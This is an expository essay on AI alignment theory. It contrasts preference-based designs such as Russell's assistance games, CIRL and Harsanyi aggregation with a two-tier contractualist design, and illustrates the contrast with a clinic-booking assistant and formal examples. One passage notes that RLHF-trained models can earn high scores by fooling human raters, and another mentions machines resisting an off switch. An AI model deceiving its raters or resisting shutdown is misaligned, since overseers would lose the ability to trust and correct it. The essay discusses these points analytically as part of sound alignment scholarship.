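# Personal preferences within justifiable limits in AI design

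## Preference satisfaction and contractualism in AI alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Because "values" is a vague word, most of the field uses preferences instead, and counts a system as aligned if it gets people what they prefer. A two-tier design follows preferences only within limits. Principles that one could justify to everyone affected exclude some actions, and the system chooses among the rest according to the user's preferences. This proposal draws on two literatures that developed separately: a formal theory of helpful machines from computer science, and contractualism, a theory of right and wrong from moral philosophy.

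### Russell's three principles and the assistance game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the preference view its best-known form in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell's target is the "standard model" of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. People rarely manage to write their objectives down completely, and a capable machine will pursue the incomplete version anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell restates the three principles that he would put in its place:

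1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Safety comes from the second principle, which makes the machine uncertain about its objective. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to stop when someone objects. An uncertain machine can learn about what a person wants from seeing her reach for the off switch, and Russell cites a proof that such a machine has no incentive to resist, at least while the person's choices are a fair guide to her preferences. The two-tier design conflicts with the first principle. If human preferences are the only objective, a machine's only ground for refusing a request can be that somebody would prefer it to refuse.

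An assistance game turns the three principles into mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out under the name in their title. There are two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world. A parameter $\theta$ encodes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$. The robot has only a prior, a spread of probabilities over the values that $\theta$ might take. At each step $t$ both players act, the world moves to a new state, and both collect the same reward $R$, which depends on the state $s$, the two actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and $\theta$. The robot observes what the human does, revises its probabilities, and picks its actions so as to make the expected total

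$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right]$$

as large as it can, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot does not take over the human's tastes. It may learn from someone's mornings that she wants coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, nobody wants a robot that wants coffee. Its job is to see that she gets some.

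Since both players score by the same $\theta$, the human has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.52$, she very slightly prefers paperclips, and left to herself she would make two of them, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that starts by treating every value of $\theta$ as equally likely will infer from two paperclips that she much prefers them, and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she has little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 on her own items but gains her 3.2 on the robot's. The behaviour that best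 serves the human on her own is not always the behaviour that best shows a machine what she wants, and a machine that infers preferences from behaviour has to allow for that.

For years researchers could solve such games only in toy worlds, with perhaps ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. A simulated player working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and finished 71% of the house. With the assistant, it needed about 158 and finished 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one episode the assistant built the walls too high. The player broke a single block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra blocks.

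Laidlaw and colleagues offer the method as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way of training chatbots. That approach trains a model to produce answers that human raters score highly, so the model can get a high score by fooling a rater. In an assistance game, the score depends on the human's true goal, so fooling the human does not raise it. Work on the theory continues. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers humans whose preferences change from round to round, while *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) covers the classic case of a fixed goal that only the human knows.

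All these games contain exactly one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies games with many people, who first show their preferences through their actions, after which the robot maximises the sum of their payoffs. This gives each person a motive to exaggerate, and much of the paper examines how far what people lose by giving a false demonstration deters them. Russell lists the case of several people among the open problems, including the difficult question of how a machine should treat the preferences of evil individuals.

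### Preferentism

The label for this whole approach comes from its critics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, borrowed the word "preferentist" from the philosophy of welfare and applied it to a cluster of four theses. One describes human choice as a rough attempt to satisfy preferences as fully as possible. Another makes it the standard of rational agency to maximise expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The remaining two say what alignment is. Preferentism in a narrower sense, as a view about alignment only, consists of those two, and it is this narrower view that the two-tier design disputes:

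- **Preference matching.** An AI system is aligned with one person when it acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- **Preference aggregation.** An AI system is aligned with many people when it acts so as to satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

"Combined" usually means a weighted sum, and there is a theorem behind the habit. The economist John Harsanyi proved it in 1955, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues retell the argument as alignment researchers use it. Suppose that each person's choices, and the machine's, meet the consistency conditions of expected utility theory, so that a number $U_i(x)$ can stand for how much person $i$ wants outcome $x$. Suppose also that everyone holds the same beliefs about what is likely, and that the machine prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever every person does. Then the machine's own scale has to take the form

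$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

with fixed weights $w_i$. The theorem does not say what the weights are. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, on the ground that a fair judge would choose as if equally likely to turn out to be anyone.

Preferentism allows for concern for others. A user who cares about strangers has preferences about them, and an assistant that matches her preferences will serve those too. Under aggregation, the strangers' own preferences also count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both matching and aggregation, mainly because preferences change with time and context, are hard to compare between people, and are sometimes unacceptable.

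### Scanlon's contractualism

Contractualism starts from the idea that we should be able to justify our actions to the people they affect. The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed this idea into a theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* opens with his formula, which holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would rule it out in the circumstances. The principles are meant to govern conduct in general, and the question is whether well-informed people could all agree to them without being forced.

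A *principle* is a general rule of conduct under which certain considerations are reason enough for anyone to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. One judges it by what would follow if people generally accepted it, not by the results of a single act. Scanlon (2025) uses privacy as an example in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*. People want strangers to stay out of their houses and want to be confident that they will, and only a generally accepted rule can give them that confidence. Small burdens also matter, because a favour that is a small burden once may be a heavy one under a rule that requires it every day.

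A *generic reason* is a reason that anyone would have in a certain type of situation, whatever their particular desires. A patient has reason to want treatment because she is ill, whatever her tastes. Readers of Scanlon disagree about why his theory relies on such reasons. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, thinks it does so mainly because nobody can find out the aims of everyone a principle might affect. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, as Martin reports, thinks generic reasons also serve a moral purpose, which is to keep peculiar preferences from counting as grounds for rejecting a principle. On either reading, one person's particular tastes do not help to decide what the rules are.

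Under contractualism, a person can *reasonably reject* a principle if it burdens her more heavily than the alternatives would burden anyone else. If every alternative would put a heavier burden on some other person, her objection fails. Contractualism compares burdens between individuals, one at a time, without adding them up across people, and this is its sharpest formal difference from preference aggregation. An act can be wrong even if nobody noticed it or complained, because the test is whether someone *could* reasonably object.

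For that reason Scanlon now regrets the name "contractualism", which suggests that morality rests on an actual or imagined contract, when he thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have. He also thinks his formula has "some serious problems", including that it can seem to demand too much of those who are able to help others, but he stands by the underlying idea of justifiability. So the formula is better treated as a working statement of that idea than as a finished test.

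### An appointment with the doctor

Suppose someone needs to see a doctor and asks an AI assistant to book an appointment. The clinic has more patients than slots. The assistant can book a free slot in her name, put her on the cancellation list and take a slot that another patient gives up, or reserve several slots under false names, let her choose one, and cancel the rest. She would prefer a late afternoon appointment with one particular doctor, and she doesn't want to pay more than she must.

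The false names may well serve those tastes best. But they also fill the calendar with patients who do not exist, and a spare appointment that the assistant cancels the evening before may go unused. An assistant built on preference matching alone would have a reason to avoid the false names only if this user dislikes cheating or fears that the clinic will find out. An assistant built on preference aggregation would also weigh the other patients' losses against her gain. It would probably reject the false names in a busy week, but might use them in a slack one.

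A two-tier assistant decides whether it may hold slots under false names before it considers the patient's preferences. If another patient could reasonably reject a principle that allowed assistants to do this, the assistant rules it out, however much she would gain and even in a week with few bookings. Open booking and the cancellation list remain. They make up the latitude, the range of actions that the principles leave open, and her preferences decide between them. If she would rather wait for the doctor she likes, the assistant puts her on the list. If she would rather get it over with, it books the first slot. In either case, it should not tell her that the other choice was wiser.

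Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe something close to this when they say that a good assistant's promotion of its user's interests should be "circumscribed" by norms against harming others. They also distinguish learning what a user prefers from learning how to assist people properly in light of their preferences, which does not vary between users in the same way. An assistance game models the first kind of learning well and could operate within the limits largely unchanged, so the two-tier design need not discard Russell's framework.

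The example leaves open where the limits fall. Using false names is an easy case because it involves a lie. It is much less clear whether an assistant may use the user's real name but check the booking page every second, and so get appointments ahead of every patient who has to telephone.

It also leaves open who sets the limits. If Scanlon is right that they depend on facts about reasons, a careful developer might work them out alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that all stakeholders negotiate and agree on, which would give the clinic and its other patients a say in what the assistant may do.

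## The two-tier proposal and the reply from preference theorists

Proponents of the two-tier design all want a machine that serves its user up to a limit, but they disagree about what sets that limit. Some appeal to people's interests and rights. Others appeal to the job the machine does, to a bargain among the people it affects, or to what one could justify to each of those people.

### Gabriel's objective constraints

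Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, gave an early statement of the idea in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He grants that an AI should be able to understand and follow what people want. But people could use it to hurt others or ruin themselves, so he suggests that it might also respect "the objective interests of sentient beings" or basic rights, which would limit what it may do for anyone.

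Gabriel reaches this view by considering six possible targets for alignment. An AI that follows *instructions* to the letter can harm people by giving them exactly what they ask for, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. One that follows *intentions* avoids this, but people can intend foolish or cruel things. *Revealed preferences*, which a machine infers from behaviour, are no safer. People want things that harm them, because of addiction or because they don't know better. They have external preferences, about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who have had hard lives and little hope and come to accept having less, so a machine that satisfied their preferences would leave them no better off.

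The usual fix is to follow *informed preferences*, the ones people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned well. This removes preferences based on mistakes but does little about malicious ones. On David Hume's view of reason, which Gabriel cites, full information and clear thinking are compatible with any goal, so a sadist could have both and still want to hurt people. An AI could instead serve people's *interests*, but theft can be in a person's interest, and framing an innocent man can be in a society's interest if it prevents a riot.

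That leaves *values*, by which Gabriel means moral principles that an individual or a society accepts. He thinks one advantage of values is that they can combine direction by the user with "a set of objective constraints". His examples are John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put the duty to obey humans below the ban on harming them.

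Both examples have two tiers, but they set very different limits. An Asimov robot would have to stop its owner from climbing without a rope, while a robot built on Mill's principle would help her climb. Gabriel's worry about self-destructive uses suggests limits like Asimov's, but contractualism suggests limits like Mill's because it concerns what people owe to one another, and a climber who risks only her own life gives other people little to object to.

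Gabriel expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing about morality, and thinks that anyone who built a single moral theory into a powerful machine would be imposing it on everyone else. He looks for principles that people could accept for their own different reasons, but does not settle on one set. He and Geoff Keeling later addressed the separate question of how to choose such principles fairly. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues have proposed a policy with three tiers.

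### The job of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base limits instead on what makes someone good at a particular job. They propose that an AI should meet the norms of its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which they sketch in four parts. A good assistant does not presume to know what a user wants. It accepts that some choices are hard, and helps her choose without pretending to know the answer. It weighs her lasting values against a passing request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people. If she wishes harm on someone out of anger, it might talk her down, and if she asks it to hurt someone directly, it might refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that it "might" do these things, which leaves open how strong the limit is.

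Only the last part protects anyone besides the user. The other parts concern how to serve her well, so on this account the role governs both the assistant's limits and its behavior within them.

Roles also help when groups want different things from an AI, a problem that pooling their preferences makes worse. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of nurses and doctors in a hospital. Both groups accept the same general principles of medical ethics, but their training may lead nurses to focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for her, and doctors to focus on diagnosis and treatment. A developer who averaged their preferences could build an AI that suits neither job.

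Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train models to meet role norms, though the developers describe this as learning preferences. When a company pays people to compare two chatbot answers, it usually asks which is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful. A rater who chooses on those terms is applying a standard, and she may rate highly a refusal that would have annoyed her as a user. If this is right, the preferences in the training data are evidence about the standard that developers are really training models to meet.

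It is a fair description of what the raters are asked to do. But the raters also decide, in effect, what "harmful" means, so the quality of the role norm depends on their judgements. If most of them fail to notice some form of discrimination, the model will probably learn to overlook it too, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge.

Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, also separate working out what a person wants from helping them get it. In their example, Ebenezer is obsessed with money and neglects his friends and everything else. They argue that he may deserve full authority over what the machine takes his goals to be, but that it doesn't follow that he has full authority over how it helps him. Under the Aristotelian approach they explore, the machine would steer him towards a moderate amount of money, as part of a good life. A two-tier assistant would leave his greed alone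 unless it hurt somebody else. So people can accept the separation and still disagree about what the limits are for.

### Bargaining, role norms or justification to each person

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their position contractualist, but they use the word broadly. It covers theories like Scanlon's and theories on which fair terms are those that benefit everyone compared with a fair starting point. Role norms are a third possible foundation for the upper tier, and the three can give different answers.

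An assistant that checks a clinic's booking page every second beats every patient who has to telephone. If the company that makes the assistant pays the clinic a fee for the extra traffic, the company and the clinic both gain. If the limits on the assistant come from a bargain, the telephoning patients have a complaint only if the starting point gave them something to bargain with. If the limits come from role norms, the test is what a good personal assistant would do. Good personal assistants have always kept ringing until they got through, so these norms seem to allow the constant checking. If the limits come from justification to each person, the patients' objection counts because of what the practice does to them, whether or not they have anything to offer in return.

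Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use more than one of these foundations. Much of their practical case rests on bargaining. They argue that no AI developer with a realistic chance of building a perfectly benevolent machine has an incentive to build it, whereas self-interested companies can agree to norms that leave all of them better off. Their moral case leans towards a more demanding idea, close to Scanlon's, that developers should be able to justify an AI's standards to each stakeholder. The two arguments fit together badly, because self-interested companies have little reason to protect people whose cooperation they don't need, and those are the people for whom the moral argument matters most.

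Later work has not resolved this disagreement. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Levine, Franklin and colleagues including both Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel, defends a form of contractualism for agents with limited time and computing power. Gabriel and Franklin's comment on that framework, *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggests putting impartial deliberation at its centre, which is closer to justification than to bargaining.

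Neither Gabriel's 2020 paper nor *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* states the limits in terms of Scanlon's generic reasons. The version of the two-tier design that uses generic reasons to set the limits and preferences to choose among the remaining actions is a reconstruction. It combines the two papers' proposals with Scanlon's theory, and neither paper proposes it.

The closest known match in AI research is a framework for machines in shared homes, presented in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026). It follows Scanlon in admitting only reasons that are "personal, individual, and generic". A person must object on her own behalf, about how the action would affect her, and in terms that anyone in her position could use. In the paper's example, one member of a couple has secretly smoked a cigarette, and a machine with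 this information must decide whether to tell the other. The smoker's privacy objection has a strength of 3. The partner's reason to be told has a strength of 2 and is based on autonomy, since people choose better when they know more. The machine follows the stronger reason and does not tell the partner. The framework never adds reasons together, so ten partners with reasons of strength 2 would not change the result.

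This framework has no lower tier, because it gives a verdict on a single action and does not let users choose among several permitted ones according to their tastes. The numbers also come from each person's own values. If the partner rated autonomy at 4, the machine would reveal the secret, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that people could change their ratings to win. A generic reason should not work that way, so the smoker should not be able to strengthen his claim to privacy by insisting on it.

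### Removing malice from the sum

Preferentists have answers to much of this. As Sparks and Wright note, Russell rejects what he calls "loyal" AI, which does whatever its owner asks, because it may help its owner harm others. He wants a machine that takes everyone's preferences into account, and a person who is about to get hurt usually has a strong preference against it. This approach deals with ordinary selfishness fairly well, but it works less well when a crowd enjoys one person's suffering.

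Suppose 1,000 people would each gain one unit of enjoyment from an AI-made video that humiliates a colleague they dislike, and she would lose 300 units. Adding these up gives a net gain of 700, which favours making the video. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up preferences, argued in 1977 that a utilitarian should exclude clearly antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Utilitarians count people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, he reasoned, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Excluding the viewers' spiteful enjoyment leaves only the colleague's loss of 300 units, so the total no longer favours making the video.

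Harsanyi derives the exclusion from the reason for counting preferences at all, which makes his answer better than one that simply adds a ban at the end. But that reason is a moral attitude held by whoever adds up the preferences. It is not one of the preferences in the sum, and his argument would apply even if everyone involved preferred otherwise.

The exclusion also conflicts with his theorem's condition that the machine should prefer one outcome to another whenever every person does. Suppose two feuding neighbours each care twice as much about the other doing badly as about doing well themselves. If a machine leaves them alone, each has a well-being of 1 and scores the outcome at $1 - 2 = -1$. If it wrecks both gardens, each has a well-being of 0 and scores the outcome at 0. Both neighbours prefer the second outcome, so a machine that meets the condition has to wreck the gardens, while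 excluding malice would require it to spare them. A preferentist can consistently apply the theorem to the preferences that remain after the exclusion, but the theorem then doesn't help in deciding which preferences to exclude.

People can all agree on something wrong without any malice. Sparks and Wright imagine a world in which everyone, including the slaves, thinks slavery is permissible, and hold that it would still be wrong. If the slaves had also come to prefer their condition, as Sen feared, every preference in that world might favour keeping slavery, and excluding preferences based on ill will would remove none of them.

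The exclusion is also narrower than the limits it is supposed to replace. Suppose the 1,000 viewers bear the colleague no grudge and would find the video just as funny if she were a fictional character. Their enjoyment is not antisocial, so it goes back into the sum, and the video goes ahead. Likewise, the patient whose assistant holds slots under false names wishes nobody ill and only wants to see a doctor, so the exclusion doesn't cover her preference either.

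### Russell on envy

Envy is more awkward than malice. In *Human Compatible*, Russell examines it with a simple model of two people, Alice and Bob. Let $w_A$ be Alice's own well-being and $w_B$ Bob's. The number $c$ stands for how much she cares about him, and is positive if she is kind and negative if she is malicious. The number $e$ stands for envy, which makes her mind how far he is ahead of her. Leaving out a further term for pride, which works the same way, her overall satisfaction is

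$$U_A = w_A + c\,w_B - e\,(w_B - w_A) = (1+e)\,w_A + (c-e)\,w_B$$

If $e$ is larger than $c$, Alice is more satisfied when Bob does worse, just as she would be if she were malicious. Her choices may even be identical in the two cases. For example, with $c = 0$ and $e = 0.25$, the formula becomes $1.25w_A - 0.25w_B$. This ranks every pair of outcomes the same way as $w_A - 0.2w_B$, the formula for someone with no envy and a caring factor of $-0.2$, so a machine could not tell from Alice's choices alone whether she is envious or malicious.

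Russell thinks designers may, with some caution, have machines give less weight to malicious preferences. He is less sure about envy. People want many things, from a good address to a place in the first team, partly because others do not have them, and a machine that ignored all such preferences would ignore much ordinary ambition.

A machine can't tell a grudge from a fair complaint by looking only at a person's preferences, because they don't contain her reasons. Suppose a brother and sister inherit a house, and he proposes to keep two-thirds of its value. She would rather force a quick sale that leaves each of them with a quarter. She would give up a twelfth of the house's value to make him five-twelfths worse off, which looks like envy, but she may also think his proposal is unfair, and she may be right. A designer could avoid the question of motives by ignoring every negative weight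 that one person puts on another's well-being, but the machine would then also ignore fair complaints.

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) welcome Russell's move away from fixed goals. But they think a machine should also respond to normative reasons, the considerations that make a goal worth adopting or not. A filter that could separate the sister's complaint from spite would already be responding to some of these reasons.

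### Moral preferences

Preferentists can also reply that people care about right and wrong, so a machine that learns their preferences will learn their morals too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish *welfare preferences*, which concern a person's own life, from *all-things-considered preferences*, which also include her moral and social views. Harsanyi's theorem fits welfare preferences most naturally, but a preferentist can add up all-things-considered preferences instead. Most people dislike cheating, even when it does them no harm. If the sum includes that dislike, using false names at the clinic may come out worse overall in a slack week as well as a busy one.

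Copyright is a better example for the preferentist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most people say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. They offer two possible justifications for still giving copyright holders a veto. A contractualist can say that respect for persons requires taking their claims of ownership seriously. Or one can say that everyone would prefer the veto on reflection, once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. A preferentist could happily accept the second justification, because it supports the same limit on the basis of preferences.

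Some technical work even selects principles by how well they match preferences. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that draws candidate principles from the reasons and values people state, groups similar ones, and has a language model summarise each group. When people have given preferences with reasons, it keeps the summaries that best predict those preferences. When they have made general statements of value, it keeps the most central summaries as a rough stand-in for consensus. A preferentist could say that the upper tier is just a compact record of what people prefer.

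But people's moral preferences are not all good. Suppose most people in a town sincerely believe that a minority religion offends God, and want an assistant to refuse to help its members find a place to worship. Their preference is moral and not malicious, and it may survive a great deal of reflection. A principle that favours the majority religion would predict the townspeople's preferences very well. If the machine counts their moral preferences in full, the minority may lose. The designer could instead count only the moral preferences that respect other people's equal standing, but then that respect sets the limit, and would do so even if few people in the town preferred it.

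Weighing a moral preference also differs from obeying a limit. Expected utility theory, which Harsanyi's theorem assumes, does not allow absolute priorities. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, she must also prefer a gamble between A and C to getting B for certain, as long as the risk of C is small enough. A preferentist can therefore give honesty enormous but not unlimited weight, so a big enough gain elsewhere will outweigh it.

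Counting moral preferences also gets the explanation backwards, because it treats people's dislike of the false names as what makes them wrong. Someone who objects to the names dislikes them because she thinks they are unfair to the other patients. If the assistant told her that it had refused because enough people felt as she did, she could reasonably reply that it should have refused anyway.

### Preferentism about rules

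A preferentist can avoid some of these difficulties by judging rules instead of single acts. Harsanyi, a rule utilitarian, held that an act is right if it follows the rules that would best satisfy preferences if everyone adopted them. A rule that allowed assistants to hold slots under false names would leave clinics unable to trust their calendars, even in quiet weeks. The rule fails, so the assistant may not use false names even in a week when nobody would be worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that one might justify broadly contractualist principles in this way.

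This reply is strong and should change what the argument is about. A preferentist of this kind would build a two-tier machine, in which rules exclude some actions and the machine follows the user's preferences in choosing among the rest. In most cases the user could not tell whether a contractualist or a preferentist had designed it.

Preferentists and contractualists would still disagree about the humiliating videos. A rule that permits them may produce the higher total if each video gives 1,000 people one unit of enjoyment and harms one person by 300 units, unless the fear of being next outweighs the difference. A contractualist compares the colleague's 300 units with each viewer's single unit, one person at a time, and rejects the video. The two sides would also disagree about the town with the minority religion, because a preferentist choosing a rule still has to say whether the majority's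 religious views count among the preferences it should satisfy.

If preference theorists have to bring in a standard that is not a preference, contractualists may likewise need preferences to apply their own standard. To decide whose burden is heavier, a contractualist has to know something about what people want. Privacy matters partly because most people care about it, and in the framework of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues, each person's own values directly determine the strength of their objections.

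Contractualists do need preferences, but as evidence of how much a burden should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare a person who would find a mask inconvenient with another who would fall severely ill if the first did not wear one. The illness should count for more, and what people generally want is good evidence of that. If the first person hated masks as strongly as the second wanted to stay well, a contractualist would still give the illness more weight, while a preferentist who counted intensity would have to weigh the two equally. But the contractualist then faces a harder question, because they must explain what makes one burden heavier than another without simply measuring how much people mind.

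### Following norms and learning human values

Some alignment researchers object, on different grounds, that the upper tier saves no work. A machine that followed norms literally would keep finding loopholes and enforcing rules where they made no sense. To follow norms well, it would have to understand their purpose, recognize when an exception is due and notice what nobody thought to write down. This requires the same understanding of human values that preferentists have been trying to give machines. Learning values and grasping the spirit of the law therefore involve much the same computation and can fail in much the same ways.

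Norms for humans also depend on human limits. Nobody made a rule against telephoning a clinic once a second, because nobody could do it. Anyone may write to a member of parliament, and this works because writing letters takes effort. An assistant that sent ten thousand different letters overnight would break no rule but wreck the practice. It would need to know what the practice is for to see the problem.

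Defenders of norms concede that literal compliance is not enough. They answer that a machine can treat a norm as an incomplete contract. It considers several readings of the norm, learns the unstated terms from how people behave and what they object to, and asks when the readings conflict about something important. It may suggest a better norm, but it waits for people to approve the change before acting on it. This takes a lot of knowledge about people, but less than preferentism does, because the machine does not have to work out how much everybody wants everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise say that an agent aligned with norms has only a limited set of constraints to learn.

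They also answer the worry that existing norms may be bad. An AI could instead follow the norms that the people affected *would* agree to under fair conditions. This deals with oppressive customs in principle, but it saves less work, since working out a hypothetical agreement among millions of people is not obviously easier than working out their preferences.

The answer works best while AI systems mostly help people do existing jobs, which laws and customs already cover. If machines take over much of the economy quickly, they will face many situations that no human norm was made for and will have to rely more on their understanding of what norms are for. Defenders of norms accept this, but add that preference theorists would be even worse off, since they would have to infer everyone's preferences about a world nobody has lived in.

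The objection does show that limits would not spare designers the work of teaching machines about human values. It does not show that the two designs are the same, because a machine can use the same knowledge in different ways. A judge deciding whether a driver took reasonable care needs to know a lot about roads, haste, tiredness and fear, but she uses that knowledge to apply a standard, not to work out which verdict would please the most people.

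## How generic reasons set the limits

A designer who wants limits that hold whatever most users happen to prefer has to find out what those limits are. Contractualism provides a test for this. It is less mechanical than an assistance game, because it has no total to maximise, but one can set it out in steps:

1. Propose a principle that permits the action in question, and at least one alternative that forbids it or permits it only on conditions.
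2. List the standpoints from which people would experience each principle. They include the positions of those who act, those they act on, and those who rely on things working as expected.
3. State the generic reasons that anyone in each standpoint would have for objecting.
4. Find the heaviest burden that any one person would bear under each principle.
5. Check whether the person with the heaviest burden could escape it under an alternative that burdens nobody else as much. If so, she can reasonably reject the principle.

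An action falls outside the limits if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permits it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*, describes the simplest way to make the comparison, which is to look only at the strongest objection that any single person has to each principle. Let $b_i(P)$ be the burden on someone in standpoint $i$ when people generally accept principle $P$. Someone can then reasonably reject $P$ if there is an alternative $Q$ for which

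$$\max_i b_i(P) > \max_i b_i(Q)$$

The notation looks more exact than the theory is, because Scanlon does not think that reasons have numerical weights. On his view, calling one reason stronger than another means only that it would be enough to settle a choice where the two conflict. The test therefore requires yes-or-no judgements about whether an objection is sufficient, and some of these questions may have no definite answer. He has also come to think that the number of people on each side can matter, which complicates the comparison when many people each bear a small burden.

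### Testing false names

In the appointment example, the principle to test is that assistants may hold slots under invented names until their users choose a slot. The alternative forbids this but still allows assistants to book appointments and use the cancellation list.

| Standpoint | If assistants may hold slots under false names | If they may not |
|---|---|---|
| Patient whose assistant wants to hold slots | Can put off choosing and still get a good slot | Must choose early, and may miss the doctor or the hour she wants |
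| Patient who finds the calendar full | Waits longer for treatment while some slots go unused | Waits only behind patients who exist |
| Clinic staff | Cannot tell how many patients will come | Can plan the day from the calendar |

The heaviest burden under the permission falls on a patient who finds the calendar full and goes without treatment while a doctor sits idle, whereas the heaviest new burden under the ban is that the user has to choose early. The patient can therefore reasonably reject the permission, and the user cannot reasonably reject the ban.

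The user may be ill too, and false names might get her seen sooner, but only if other people's assistants don't do the same. Suppose the clinic has 40 slots in a week and 50 patients who want one. With honest booking, ten patients go without. If every assistant holds four slots, the first ten assistants fill the calendar, then use ten slots and release thirty. If ten of those are released too late for anyone to take, 20 patients go without. A general permission to book this way would therefore make a sick person less likely to be seen.

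Scanlon uses the same kind of reasoning to answer a case of Parfit's. Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. White's greater stake doesn't settle whether White could reject a principle that lets Grey keep the organ, because a principle that entitled people to demand organs would also apply to White, who could keep the new one only until someone else would benefit from it more. Scanlon compares overlooking this with Kant's example of a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't mean to keep. The false promise works only because people generally believe promises, just as a false name gets a slot only because the clinic trusts its calendar.

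The organ case also shows why the test is not too demanding. A sicker patient somewhere in the city would nearly always gain more from an appointment than the person who booked it. If assistants had to give up a booking whenever such a patient appeared, nobody could rely on an appointment, and people who are often ill would suffer most. A principle that ordinarily lets patients keep their bookings therefore passes the test.

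A user might propose a narrower permission that allows false names only when there are slots to spare. She would gain very little from it, because in a slack week she can book a real slot and move it later. The clinic still could not trust its calendar. Scanlon treats exceptions to promises the same way. Even if breaking a particular promise would do more good than keeping it, one must also consider how far a general exception of that kind would weaken people's ability to rely on promises.

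Sometimes the comparison turns up an alternative better than either a permission or a ban. The clinic could let each patient hold two slots in her real name and release one two days ahead. If this worked well for everyone else, a nurse with unpredictable shifts could reasonably reject a flat rule of one booking per person.

There may be several such systems, all fair. Adams (2001) objects that if two complete sets of principles are both reasonable, adopting one means rejecting the other, so it seems that people can reasonably reject either. Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices partly answers this objection. Under that principle, it is wrong to break a widely accepted practice if people need some such practice to avoid a result that everyone has strong reason not to want, and the accepted one is not unfair or needlessly burdensome. For example, a clinic needs some way to share out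 its slots, such as a queue or a lottery, and an assistant should follow whichever one it finds in use. The answer is only partial because people who disagree about how much they owe to strangers may have no established practice to fall back on.

### Urgency and intensity

The clinic comparison relied on the assumption that going without treatment is a heavier burden than choosing early. A preference theorist would first ask how much each patient minds their burden.

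In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) explained why he thought this was the wrong measure. Almost any moral theory needs some standard for comparing what different people gain and lose. Scanlon calls a standard *subjective* if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and *objective* otherwise. His example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man prefers the monument to the food, but Scanlon says it doesn't follow that he has as strong a claim to other people's help with the monument as he would have to their help in getting enough to eat.

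*Urgency* is the strength of a claim on others, and *intensity* is how badly someone wants a thing. The man wants the monument more intensely than he wants food, but his need for food is more urgent.

The example concerns what he can demand from others, not what he may do with what he has. This answers the objection that it can seem paternalistic, since people who care about him might think it arrogant to offer him bread when he cares most about the monument. He is free to skip meals to pay for stone, and a two-tier assistant would help him find a quarry. But other people would have to give something up to help him, and they can fairly ask for a reason whose force they can see. Thomas Nagel drew a similar contrast in 1986. Anyone has a reason to want another person's headache to stop, but if that person badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, other people have little reason to care whether he gets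 to the top.

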